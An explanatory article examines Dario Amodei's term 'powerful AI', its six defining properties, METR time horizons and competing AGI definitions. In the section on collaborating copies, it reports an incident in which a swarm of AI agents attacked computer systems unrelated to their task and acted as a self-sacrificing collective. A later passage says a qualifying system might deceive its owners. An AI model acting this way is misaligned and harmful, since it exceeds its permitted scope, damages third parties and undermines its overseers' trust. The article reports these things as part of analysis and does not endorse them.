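# Powerful AI: what the term means, how it differs from artificial general intelligence, and the forecast that it would arrive around 2026

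## The origin of the term, and some background

"Powerful AI" means artificial intelligence that would exceed Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, carry out long tasks without supervision, and run as millions of copies at the same time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the phrase this meaning in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which defines it by six properties. He thought it could come as early as 2026. He preferred the phrase to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the older and far more common term for AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks.

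### Technical background

Amodei expected powerful AI to be similar in form to the large language models (LLMs) of 2024. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as writing, translating or summarising. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by over 100 experts, describe how developers build such models. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training then refines the model. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT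 Technology Review article, reinforcement learning drove the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

A language model by itself only produces output in response to input. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, and adding software ("scaffolding") that lets it plan and act over many steps. A user can then give the agent a goal in ordinary language and leave it to work with little supervision. Amodei's definition requires such an agent.

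"Compute" is short for computational resources, meaning specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. This is why Amodei's definition refers to millions of copies.

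Scaling laws are empirical relationships between a model's performance and its size, the amount of training data and the amount of compute. Developers use them to estimate how much a larger training run will improve a model before paying for it. But developers cannot tell from a smooth improvement in measured performance at what point a model will be able to do a particular job. They have also found gains outside the initial training run. Models do better on hard problems in mathematics, software and science when they can use more compute to write out intermediate steps before answering.

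A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Some popular benchmarks are exams for humans, such as the bar exam. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects to these in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A person who passes the bar exam can probably do a number of other things too, but a machine with the same score may not be able to, since it may be repeating material from its training data. Another problem with benchmarks is that once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores are too close to tell them apart.

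The time horizon is meant to express benchmark results in a unit that people can picture. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on each task in a large set, mostly software tasks. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and estimates how their success rate changes with task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR also publishes an 80 percent version. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of five hours has about an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert five hours, however long the agent itself takes.

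These estimates have grown quickly and become less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second figure's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's set contained few tasks long enough to test the model. In November 2026 METR published a new set with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own account of the update, that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

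A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A claim that AI "can do a week of work" can be compared with Amodei's definition, which covers most fields at once, only if it includes both the domain and the success rate.

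### How "artificial general intelligence" came into use

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects molecule by molecule. He worried about an arms race between states with fully automated weapons factories, and saw artificial intelligence as a second route to the same danger. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and able to replace a human mind in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems did not have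 to be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they could replace people at the task.

Gubrud also saw that such a machine would differ from a human expert in ways unrelated to intelligence. Its owner could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years, and could network "armies" of copies to work on one large problem. Both ideas reappear in Amodei's definition 27 years later.

The phrase spread from a different source. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he knew would be too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later cofounded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked it better than the alternatives and began to use it widely.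 He dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title.

One alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel objected to it for two reasons. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed a needless insult to the people who had built them. It also had a separate meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

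AGI's advocates wanted to contrast it with narrow AI, meaning systems for a single task or a few similar ones. The best-known narrow system of the time was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Mitchell told Scientific American that some researchers took up "AGI" to return to the field's original goal of a broadly capable machine, which they thought their colleagues had lost sight of while absorbed in games and other single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI research then, remembers the term as a pejorative. She says it divided researchers into those with a serious aim and those without one, even though much of the "narrow" work later helped to advance the field. The contrast with narrow AI survives in *Artificial general intelligence*, a page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, which defines AGI as competence that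 carries over from one domain to another.

In 2002, that contrast distinguished existing systems from a distant goal. It is less useful for that today, because one language model can write code, translate and answer questions about biology. Bengio and colleagues contrast narrow AI with "general-purpose AI", their term for products already on sale. People who wanted "AGI" to keep referring to something in the future had to add conditions to its definition, and they added different ones. Mitchell notes that common definitions also dropped physical tasks once it was clear how badly machines handled physical objects, leaving only mental tasks, and later only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

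Goertzel recognized the term's weakness early. He wrote that no real intelligence is completely general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside some abstract mathematics, but he kept the term because it was catching on. By 2024 companies were using it in their publicity. Microsoft researchers had announced "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4 in 2023, and in May 2024 OpenAI described its next model as a step on the "path to AGI". The psychologist Alison Gopnik called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

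### Amodei's essay and his reasons for a new name

Amodei published his essay a few months after that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had until then spoken mostly about the dangers of AI, and he wanted to describe what might go well. The essay covers five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. In each, he asks how much could change in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and he uses his definition of the term to mark when that period begins. He says that he is assuming a definition, that there is room to disagree with it, and that when such AI will arrive is a subject for a separate essay.

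He argues against "AGI" only in the third footnote, where he calls it "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He says he prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", which convey what he means without the hype.

In the footnote, Amodei objects to "AGI" because it is imprecise and carries baggage. A new name doesn't fix the imprecision, and "powerful" is, if anything, vaguer than "general". The essay's precision comes from its list of properties, which Amodei could have attached to "AGI" as well. But a new name can help with the baggage, since that is a matter of association. In the body of the essay, he explains that discussions of radical AI futures often come with uploaded minds, space exploration and a cyberpunk mood, which lead people to take the claims less seriously. He says these associations also bring in unstated assumptions about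 what sort of future is desirable. He also objects to leaders of AI companies who talk about the world after AGI as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

The second name he offers is more informative because it specifies a level and a subject, but it fits his own definition poorly. The definition includes writing extremely good novels, which is neither science nor engineering, and it requires the AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, which is above expert level. Amodei continued to use "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about the risks.

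### Loose and defined uses

"Powerful AI" is awkward as a technical term because people were already using both words in their ordinary sense. Goertzel describes his book of the early 2000s as a collection of approaches to "powerful AI", meaning AI at the human level and beyond, but he doesn't have a list of properties in mind. Official documents use "powerful" and "advanced" just as loosely. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described their report as a synthesis of research on "advanced AI", and wrote of "increasingly powerful AI agents". Their example of an agent is Manus, a product that searches the web, writes software and makes purchases online, but is not smarter than Nobel Prize winners. When they need a fixed scope, they use a different term, general-purpose AI, and define it. The European Union's AI Act likewise ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose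 models.

Readers of a policy document or speech should therefore assume that "powerful AI" has the loose sense unless the writer refers to Amodei's list. The difference matters most in predictions and rules. For example, "Powerful AI needs oversight" is about products on the market in the loose sense, but about something much more capable in Amodei's. Amodei himself uses both senses, since he also writes of "very powerful AI" and "incredibly powerful AI", where "powerful" is a matter of degree.

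He is also an interested party, because Anthropic builds and sells AI systems of the kind he expects to develop into powerful AI. Newsroom America mentioned in November 2026 that the company had just sold shares to the public in a "blockbuster" offering. Amodei raised the problem of self-interest in the essay when he explained why Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI. He wrote that companies that dwell on the benefits can sound like propagandists, and that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance expression for publicly promoting what one already owns. He did not extend this warning to his definition or his date. Yet a forecast that the technology is about two years away is also useful to a company that has to persuade investors to pay for compute.

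His position also gives him better information than most forecasters have. Bengio and colleagues point out that the public knows little about how companies develop their most advanced models, and even less about models used only internally. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Amodei's confidence comes from inside knowledge and how much from his stake in the outcome, which is a good reason to test his forecast against measurements that Anthropic does not control.

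## The definition of powerful AI, property by property

A system qualifies as powerful AI only if it has all six properties Amodei lists. He allows that it could have a different architecture from the language models of 2024, consist of several interacting models, or be trained differently. Amodei wrote the list to give readers a concrete picture, and it is harder to apply as a test.

### Intelligence above a Nobel Prize winner's

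In terms of "pure intelligence", the model must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and Amodei lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He says it could, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, and write difficult codebases (the full source code of large programs) from scratch. In a footnote, he describes intelligence as a general ability to solve problems across many domains, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Researchers disagree about whether people have one such ability or a collection of separate ones. Amodei sets that debate aside, but it affects how to tell whether a model meets his definition. If there is one general ability, a model that beats laureates in three fields will probably beat them in the rest; otherwise, someone has to check each field.

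The Nobel Prize is an awkward standard for intelligence. Three of the five fields, mathematics, programming and engineering, have no Nobel Prize. Committees also award the science prizes for particular discoveries, which can owe as much to years of work or good luck as to intelligence. Amodei partly answers this by pointing out that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. But he doesn't specify whether the model has to beat laureates in their own fields, which would be much harder than, for example, writing better novels than a chemistry laureate.

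Amodei's three examples are the nearest thing to a criterion, but some are easier to check than others. A computer can check a proof, and a team can run a codebase to see whether it works, but readers will disagree about how good a novel is. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify. He gave writing a novel as an example, along with planning a mission to Mars and making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, though he was "almost certain" that models would learn to do these tasks.

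Amodei writes in the essay that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Regularly finding such overlooked uses for existing knowledge would be a better test of a model in biology than a prize, and a model that did so would be intelligent in his sense.

Suppose a model proves famous open theorems and writes better software than any person, but its ideas in biology are only as good as a capable student's and its novels are dull. Whether the model qualifies as powerful AI depends on what Amodei means by "relevant". If he means relevant to scientific progress, biology matters a great deal and the novels don't matter. If he means relevant to the economy, law and management should count too, although he doesn't list them. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay, Amodei grants that AI models have different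 strengths and weaknesses from people, but argues that they are "advancing fairly uniformly along every dimension", so an uneven profile may not matter in the end. That would mean the weak fields soon catch up, but if he is wrong, a model could remain a borderline case for years.

### Every interface of a human working virtually

The model must have every interface available to a person working remotely: text, audio, video, control of a mouse and keyboard, and internet access. It must also be able to do anything these allow, including taking actions online, taking directions from people and giving them, ordering materials, directing experiments, and watching and making videos. Amodei requires it to do all of these tasks more skillfully than the most capable humans in the world.

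Patel suggested an everyday test, the job of his own video editors. Amodei replied that powerful AI would be able to do it, using a computer screen to watch the earlier interviews, look at the edit history, read viewers' comments on social media, and question Patel and his staff. He added that models first had to become very good at using a computer, and that this was one of the things limiting their use at work. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer tasks, rising from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months.

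The wording leaves unclear whether a model meets this property if it bypasses the interface and sends instructions directly to other programs, as software often can. A model that books travel and edits video this way might get better results than any human and still be clumsy with a mouse. An employer probably wouldn't care that such a model fails a literal reading of the property.

### "Most relevant fields" against "the most capable humans"

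The intelligence property requires the model to surpass a Nobel Prize winner in "most" fields, while the interface property requires it to surpass the best human alive at every task. Almost all intellectual work is now done on a computer, so a strict reading of the interface property makes the intelligence property redundant. For example, a model that directs biology experiments more skillfully than any human is already better than every biologist at deciding what to try next.

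Directing experiments and giving directions to people depend mostly on judgement, so it is hard to remove the conflict by reading "skill" as skill in operating the interface, such as clicking, listening and cutting video. Amodei does not seem to have noticed the two standards, because he introduces the stricter one with "again", as if repeating himself.

Amodei's later writing supports the strict reading. In January 2026 he described the members of his imagined country as "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", and in a footnote he wrote of AI "more capable than everyone". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, treats "powerful AI" as Amodei's term for superintelligence. However, Anthropic (2025) used a lower standard in a submission to the White House, with "matching or exceeding" in place of "smarter than" and no mention of the most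 capable humans.

On the strict reading, a model fails to qualify if even one film editor has better comic timing. Nobody could finish checking that a model qualifies, because Amodei's list of tasks ends with "and so on". An evaluator could apply only the looser reading, which requires a model to beat leading experts in most fields and be highly competent in the rest.

### Autonomous work for hours, days or weeks

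A user can give the model a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and the model completes it independently "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification as necessary. The model has to handle the whole assignment. In a January 2026 footnote, Amodei distinguishes writing all of the code from doing a software engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, installation, managing cloud computers and improving the product over several rounds. He told Patel that people had repeatedly confused the two. He set out separate milestones, in order: AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90 percent of the engineer's tasks, then all of them. The autonomy property concerns the tasks, so the number of lines a model writes is not evidence that it has this property.

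It is unclear whose hours, days and weeks Amodei means. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a November 2025 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the task might be one that would take an experienced human a week, or the AI might itself run for a week without human involvement. These readings differ greatly if the AI is fast. A model that runs without a break for a week works for 168 hours. At 10 times human speed, it does 1,680 hours' worth of human work, or about ten months of a full-time job at 40 hours a week. At 100 times human speed, it does more than eight years' worth. METR's time horizons measure tasks by how long they take humans, so comparing them with Amodei's definition assumes the first reading, which is easier to meet.

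The clause about clarification leaves a smaller gap, because it doesn't specify how often the model may ask. A good employee asks a few questions at the start and perhaps one or two later. A model that stops every half hour for approval is also "asking for clarification", but its user has to supervise it throughout a week-long task.

### No body, but control of physical tools

Powerful AI exists only on computers, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through them. Amodei says only that it could "in theory" design robots or equipment for its own use, so a model can qualify without having designed any. It would be enough for the model to run an automated laboratory by choosing the experiment, sending instructions to the machines, reading the results and planning the next round.

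Most laboratories are not fully automated, and many instruments still need someone to load them. Amodei accounts for this by describing a "virtual biologist" that either controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. But if giving orders to people is enough, a model that cannot operate any machine could satisfy the property by writing messages.

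He also sets no level of skill for controlling physical tools, as he does for interfaces. This makes METR's two-minute time horizon for making coffee, from January 2026, hard to judge against this part of the definition. A model that can move a robot arm but spills the coffee does control a physical tool. Amodei expects people to keep an advantage in the physical world for a significant time, possibly even after powerful AI arrives, so he can't have meant that the model must be better than people at physical tasks.

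### Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed

The computers that trained the model must be able to run millions of copies of it, and each copy must take in information and produce actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei expected computing clusters to be large enough to run that many copies by about 2027. The number of copies depends on the owner's hardware as well as on the model, so two companies with identical models could run different numbers of copies.

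Because the definition counts the copies that the training cluster could run, more efficient training could also make a powerful AI fail the definition. If engineers found a way to train the same model on a tenth of the chips, those chips could run only a tenth as many copies, even though the model would be no worse and the company could rent more chips. Amodei presumably cares about how many copies somebody can run, and used the size of the training cluster as a convenient way to estimate it.

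Amodei bases the figure for speed on reading and writing. He explains in a footnote that AI systems in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds, which he puts at 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and up to then the two effects had roughly cancelled out. But a model that reasons before it answers writes much more than its user sees. If it produces 100 pages of intermediate steps for a one-page answer, at 20 seconds a page, the answer takes over half an hour. A person who writes 100 times more slowly than the model would finish the page in about the same time. Amodei's wording, "absorb information and generate actions", could refer to how fast a model produces text or how fast it finishes a task.

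He also allows that slow software or the physical world may limit the model, so a copy that spends most of the day waiting for other programs to respond can still qualify.

### Copies that work alone or together

Each copy can work on its own task, or the copies can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Independent work requires little beyond the earlier properties, but to collaborate, the copies must also divide a project, share results, notice when their decisions conflict, and combine their work. A large piece of software or a long research programme that many copies completed together would be good evidence that they can collaborate.

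Human collaboration is a vague standard, since it includes everything from a string quartet to a national economy. People in a large organisation also think differently from one another, while copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Redwood Research considers whether "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" includes the range of thinking found in a large company. If it doesn't, and if that range matters for research, AI could replace any single employee but would need a lot of human help to replace the whole company. Redwood Research rejects this interpretation because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses". That is a reasonable guess about what Amodei meant, but it doesn't show that a million copies would think differently enough from one another.

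Copies can also collaborate in ways that nobody wants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He writes that they essentially acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", with agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Few human teams behave like that. This behaviour counts towards the property if the property is only about the ability to coordinate, but not if the comparison with humans also covers how colleagues normally treat each other and their employer.

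### The "country of geniuses" and its arithmetic

Amodei summarises the six properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". "Geniuses" refers to the intelligence property and "country" to the number of copies. A rough calculation, not Amodei's own, illustrates the scale. One copy working all 8,760 hours of a year at 10 times human speed would do 87,600 hours of human work, or about 44 work-years of 2,000 hours each. A million copies would do about 44 million work-years in the same year.

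| Human work-years done in one calendar year | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 44 | 438 |
| One million copies | 44 million | 438 million |
| 50 million copies | 2.2 billion | 22 billion |

The calculation assumes that no copy ever waits, fails or repeats another's work, so the real output would be lower.

In January 2026 Amodei asked readers to imagine "say, 50 million people" appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. At an ordinary human pace, they would do about as much work as a million copies running day and night at 10 times human speed, which fits his definition. But he also gives them a speed advantage. He writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", which is above the range in his definition, and then that the country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Fifty million geniuses working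 day and night at 10 times human speed would do about 2.2 billion work-years a year, 50 times as much as the million copies. The 50 million figure is best read as an illustration of scale.

Some press coverage treated Amodei's description as a forecast. Fortune announced in the headline of *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that every AI cluster "will have" the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Amodei had described one imaginary country and introduced the number with "say".

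Adding up work-years also ignores the fact that some steps must come before others. Suppose a proof would take one mathematician 44 working years, and each step depends on the result of the one before. A single copy at 10 times human speed needs about a year, and so do a million copies, because no copy can start a step until the step before it is finished. For a project like this, the relevant entry in the table is 44, not 44 million. Extra copies help when the work splits into independent parts, such as testing a million different molecules on a computer.

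Experiments add delays that faster thinking can't remove. Suppose a project has five rounds, each with four weeks of growing cells and four weeks of analysis, and the results of each round determine the next experiment. People would take 40 weeks. At 10 times human speed, the analysis shrinks from 20 weeks to two, but growing the cells still takes 20, so the project takes 22 weeks. At 100 times human speed, it takes just over 20. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned to Patel when discussing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own work. If a fraction p of a job goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Growing cells takes up half of the original 40 weeks, so faster analysis can't make the project more than twice as fast.

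Amodei accepts that experiments often have to be done in sequence and that some discoveries have "serial dependence", meaning that scientists need one before they can make the next. But he thinks many discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. How much a country of geniuses could achieve in a year therefore depends heavily on how many discoveries are independent.

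### What the definition leaves out

None of the six properties concerns consciousness. Amodei treats intelligence as the ability to solve problems, so a model could qualify whether or not it experiences anything. Gubrud's 1997 definition of "advanced artificial general intelligence" did not require consciousness either.

The definition also doesn't specify what goals the AI has, if any. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the geniuses could have "an extremely wide range of motivations", from completely obedient to strange and alien, and that the first thing he would want to know about the country is its intentions. So although the comparison with a smart employee suggests a system that does what people ask, a system that deceives its owners can also be powerful AI. This makes the term usable in discussions of risk, because a definition that required obedience would exclude the worst cases.

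Learning on the job is a more difficult omission. Amodei counts learning as part of intelligence, but in a footnote to the 2024 essay he allows it to be either training or temporary learning "in context", where a model picks something up from the material it is given and loses it when the session ends. Patel objected that his human editors become valuable over about six months, as they learn his taste and his audience's, and that he had no comparable way to help a model improve. Amodei answered that a model already knows far more than any new employee, and that it can read a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at once, which would take a person days or weeks. He thought these two abilities might be enough for a country of geniuses, though he wasn't sure. He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

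Coding agents support his argument, since engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that a model is new to the company. Patel replied that coding is unusual because the codebase contains nearly everything a programmer needs to know. They disagree about how much of an experienced employee's knowledge is in a form that a model can read. In jobs where little of it is, a model that starts afresh every day would have trouble matching the "smart employee" in the definition.

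Amodei sets no explicit limit on cost, and near the end of the 2024 essay he considers an AI that does everything better than people but remains expensive at some tasks. But his requirement for millions of copies limits the cost more than he acknowledges. If the training cluster cost $10 billion a year to run, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, each of a million copies would cost $10,000 a year. If each copy did 44 work-years of work in that time, the equivalent of a year of human work would cost about $230. A model too expensive to compete with people in most jobs would probably also be too expensive to run in such numbers.

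Finally, the definition doesn't specify a success rate. When Amodei cited METR's measurements in 2026 as a sign of progress, he used the 50 percent time horizon, but employers expect people to complete far more than half of their assignments. Small differences in reliability become large ones over a long task. Suppose a week-long project has five stages and a model never catches and corrects its own mistakes. If it completes each stage with a probability of 80 percent, it finishes the project only about a third of the time. At 99 percent per stage, it finishes 95 percent of the time. Two evaluators could test the same model on the same week-long tasks and disagree about whether it has the autonomy property because one requires a 50 percent success rate and the other requires 95 percent.

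### The wording in 2024, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for the government's AI plan. A section on what the company means by "powerful AI" refers readers to Amodei's essay but lists only four properties.

| | Amodei, October 2024 and January 2026 | Anthropic, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including writing | "Matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; writing not listed |
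| Interfaces | All those of a human working virtually, with more skill than the most capable humans | All those of a human doing digital work; no level of skill |
| Autonomy | Tasks of hours, days or weeks | Tasks of hours, days or weeks |
| Physical tools | Control through a computer; could in theory design its own | Control through digital connections |
| Copies and speed | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Not included |
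| Collaboration | Copies work alone or together | Not included |

A model that only matches a Nobel Prize winner meets the 2025 version of the definition but not the original. The same is true of a brilliant model that is too slow or too expensive to run in large numbers. Anthropic kept the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and explained it as a concentration of intellectual capability, although the 2025 version doesn't require the many copies that made "country" fit. Anthropic's web page about the submission lists the same four properties but omits the phrase.

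Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, also used the lower standard, "match or exceed", in an interview with Politico. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the interview in *5 Questions for Jack Clark*.

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that he would "simply repeat" his original definition, and he did so almost exactly, with a few changes in punctuation. He left out the footnotes that explained what he meant by "intelligence" and gave the basis for the figure of 10 to 100 times human speed. By June he was using the term without the list of properties. *Policy on the AI Exponential* refers to "Powerful AI, or 'a country of geniuses in a datacenter'", as if the two were interchangeable.

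Amodei appears to treat all the versions as one. In the February interview, Patel read out parts of the March 2025 wording, including "matching or exceeding", and Amodei replied that the description came from *Machines of Loving Grace*. Redwood Research raises the possibility that "powerful AI" covers a range of ability, with the 2024 description in the middle or upper part and Anthropic's predictions referring to the start. It concludes that using the term this way would be misleading because the two descriptions are so similar. They are similar in tone, but the 2025 version is considerably easier to meet, so anyone judging whether powerful AI has arrived should state which version they are using.

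### Attempts at a test for the whole definition

Because the properties are hard to check one at a time, Redwood Research infers from them what powerful AI should be able to do, and proposes testing for those abilities instead. Powerful AI should be able to take over AI research and development with virtually no human help, and keep progress at least as fast as it would be with human researchers. It should be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work of almost any single company or laboratory in most relevant fields. It should also be able to do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all at once, because there might not be enough chips. Redwood Research guesses that there would be enough chips for more than a quarter of such work in the United States.

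These tests are much easier to apply than "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", since employees of an AI company would know whether it still needed its researchers. But the tests are inferences, and they change the emphasis of the definition. They leave out writing novels and make AI research the main test, although Amodei doesn't list it among his fields. They also assume that powerful AI could replace whole teams, which is the interpretation of "country" that Redwood Research had to choose for itself.

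Amodei has suggested a simpler test. He told Patel that if such a system existed, "We would know it", and so would everyone in Washington, though people in rural areas might not. In February 2026 he thought it very clear that nobody had built one yet. The test works well for systems far above or below the threshold, but less well near it, where informed people are most likely to disagree. It also assumes that the system is in public use, which the definition does not require. Redwood Research accepts that a company could keep powerful AI secret for a while, but expects strong public evidence within a short period, either from the release of the model or something close to it, or from transparency measures.

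## How powerful AI differs from AGI and from superintelligence

How much powerful AI differs from AGI depends on the definition of AGI. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes the term as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Definitions differ on whether a machine must match people or outperform them, and some stress paid work while others stress the ability to learn or the full range of human mental abilities.

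### The main definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify which humans, or whether the work includes physical jobs such as plumbing. "Most" could refer to the number of different jobs, the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition close to the charter's, but it only requires a system to match people at most such work and puts little weight on autonomy.

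Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced the single threshold with a scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English only against adults who are fluent in English. A system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. To be AGI at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They think Competent AGI best matches many older definitions, and they place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional AGI.

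AGI as Morris and colleagues define it does not need a body, but it must be able to learn new skills and to recognise when to ask a person for help. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, because the owner of a capable system may choose to give it little freedom. They do not specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass, a gap that Scientific American also pointed out. Morris and colleagues sort systems only into narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

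François Chollet, who created the ARC series of benchmarks, objects to treating skill as a measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system turns its existing knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from the old ones. With enough practice, a system can become superb at one game without learning anything that helps it with another. According to a passage quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Chollet thinks AGI would efficiently pick up new skills and solve problems that nobody had designed or trained it to solve.

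The latest test of this idea, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares its efficiency with a human player's. At the launch in March 2026, human testers solved all 135 environments on their first try, and every leading model scored under 1 percent, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. The scoring is harsh, and some people think it is unfair. It squares the ratio of human steps to machine steps, so a model that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 gets 1 percent. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved a game slowly. The results are also for models available that spring, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have since had successors.

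Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", as Toner quotes him. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to test for much the same thing. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would give the same tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and record the AI's percentile on each faculty.

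Burnell and colleagues report the ten results separately rather than as a total, so a strength in one faculty cannot hide a weakness in another. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in it. Their example profiles describe hypothetical systems. They write that researchers have to fill large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition before anyone can test real systems properly.

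### The ten-domain test and its scores

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. They published scores for AI systems, using tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. Psychologists have studied for more than a century which abilities tend to go together, meaning that people who are good at one are usually good at the other. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises the results into a hierarchy of broad abilities, each containing several narrow ones.

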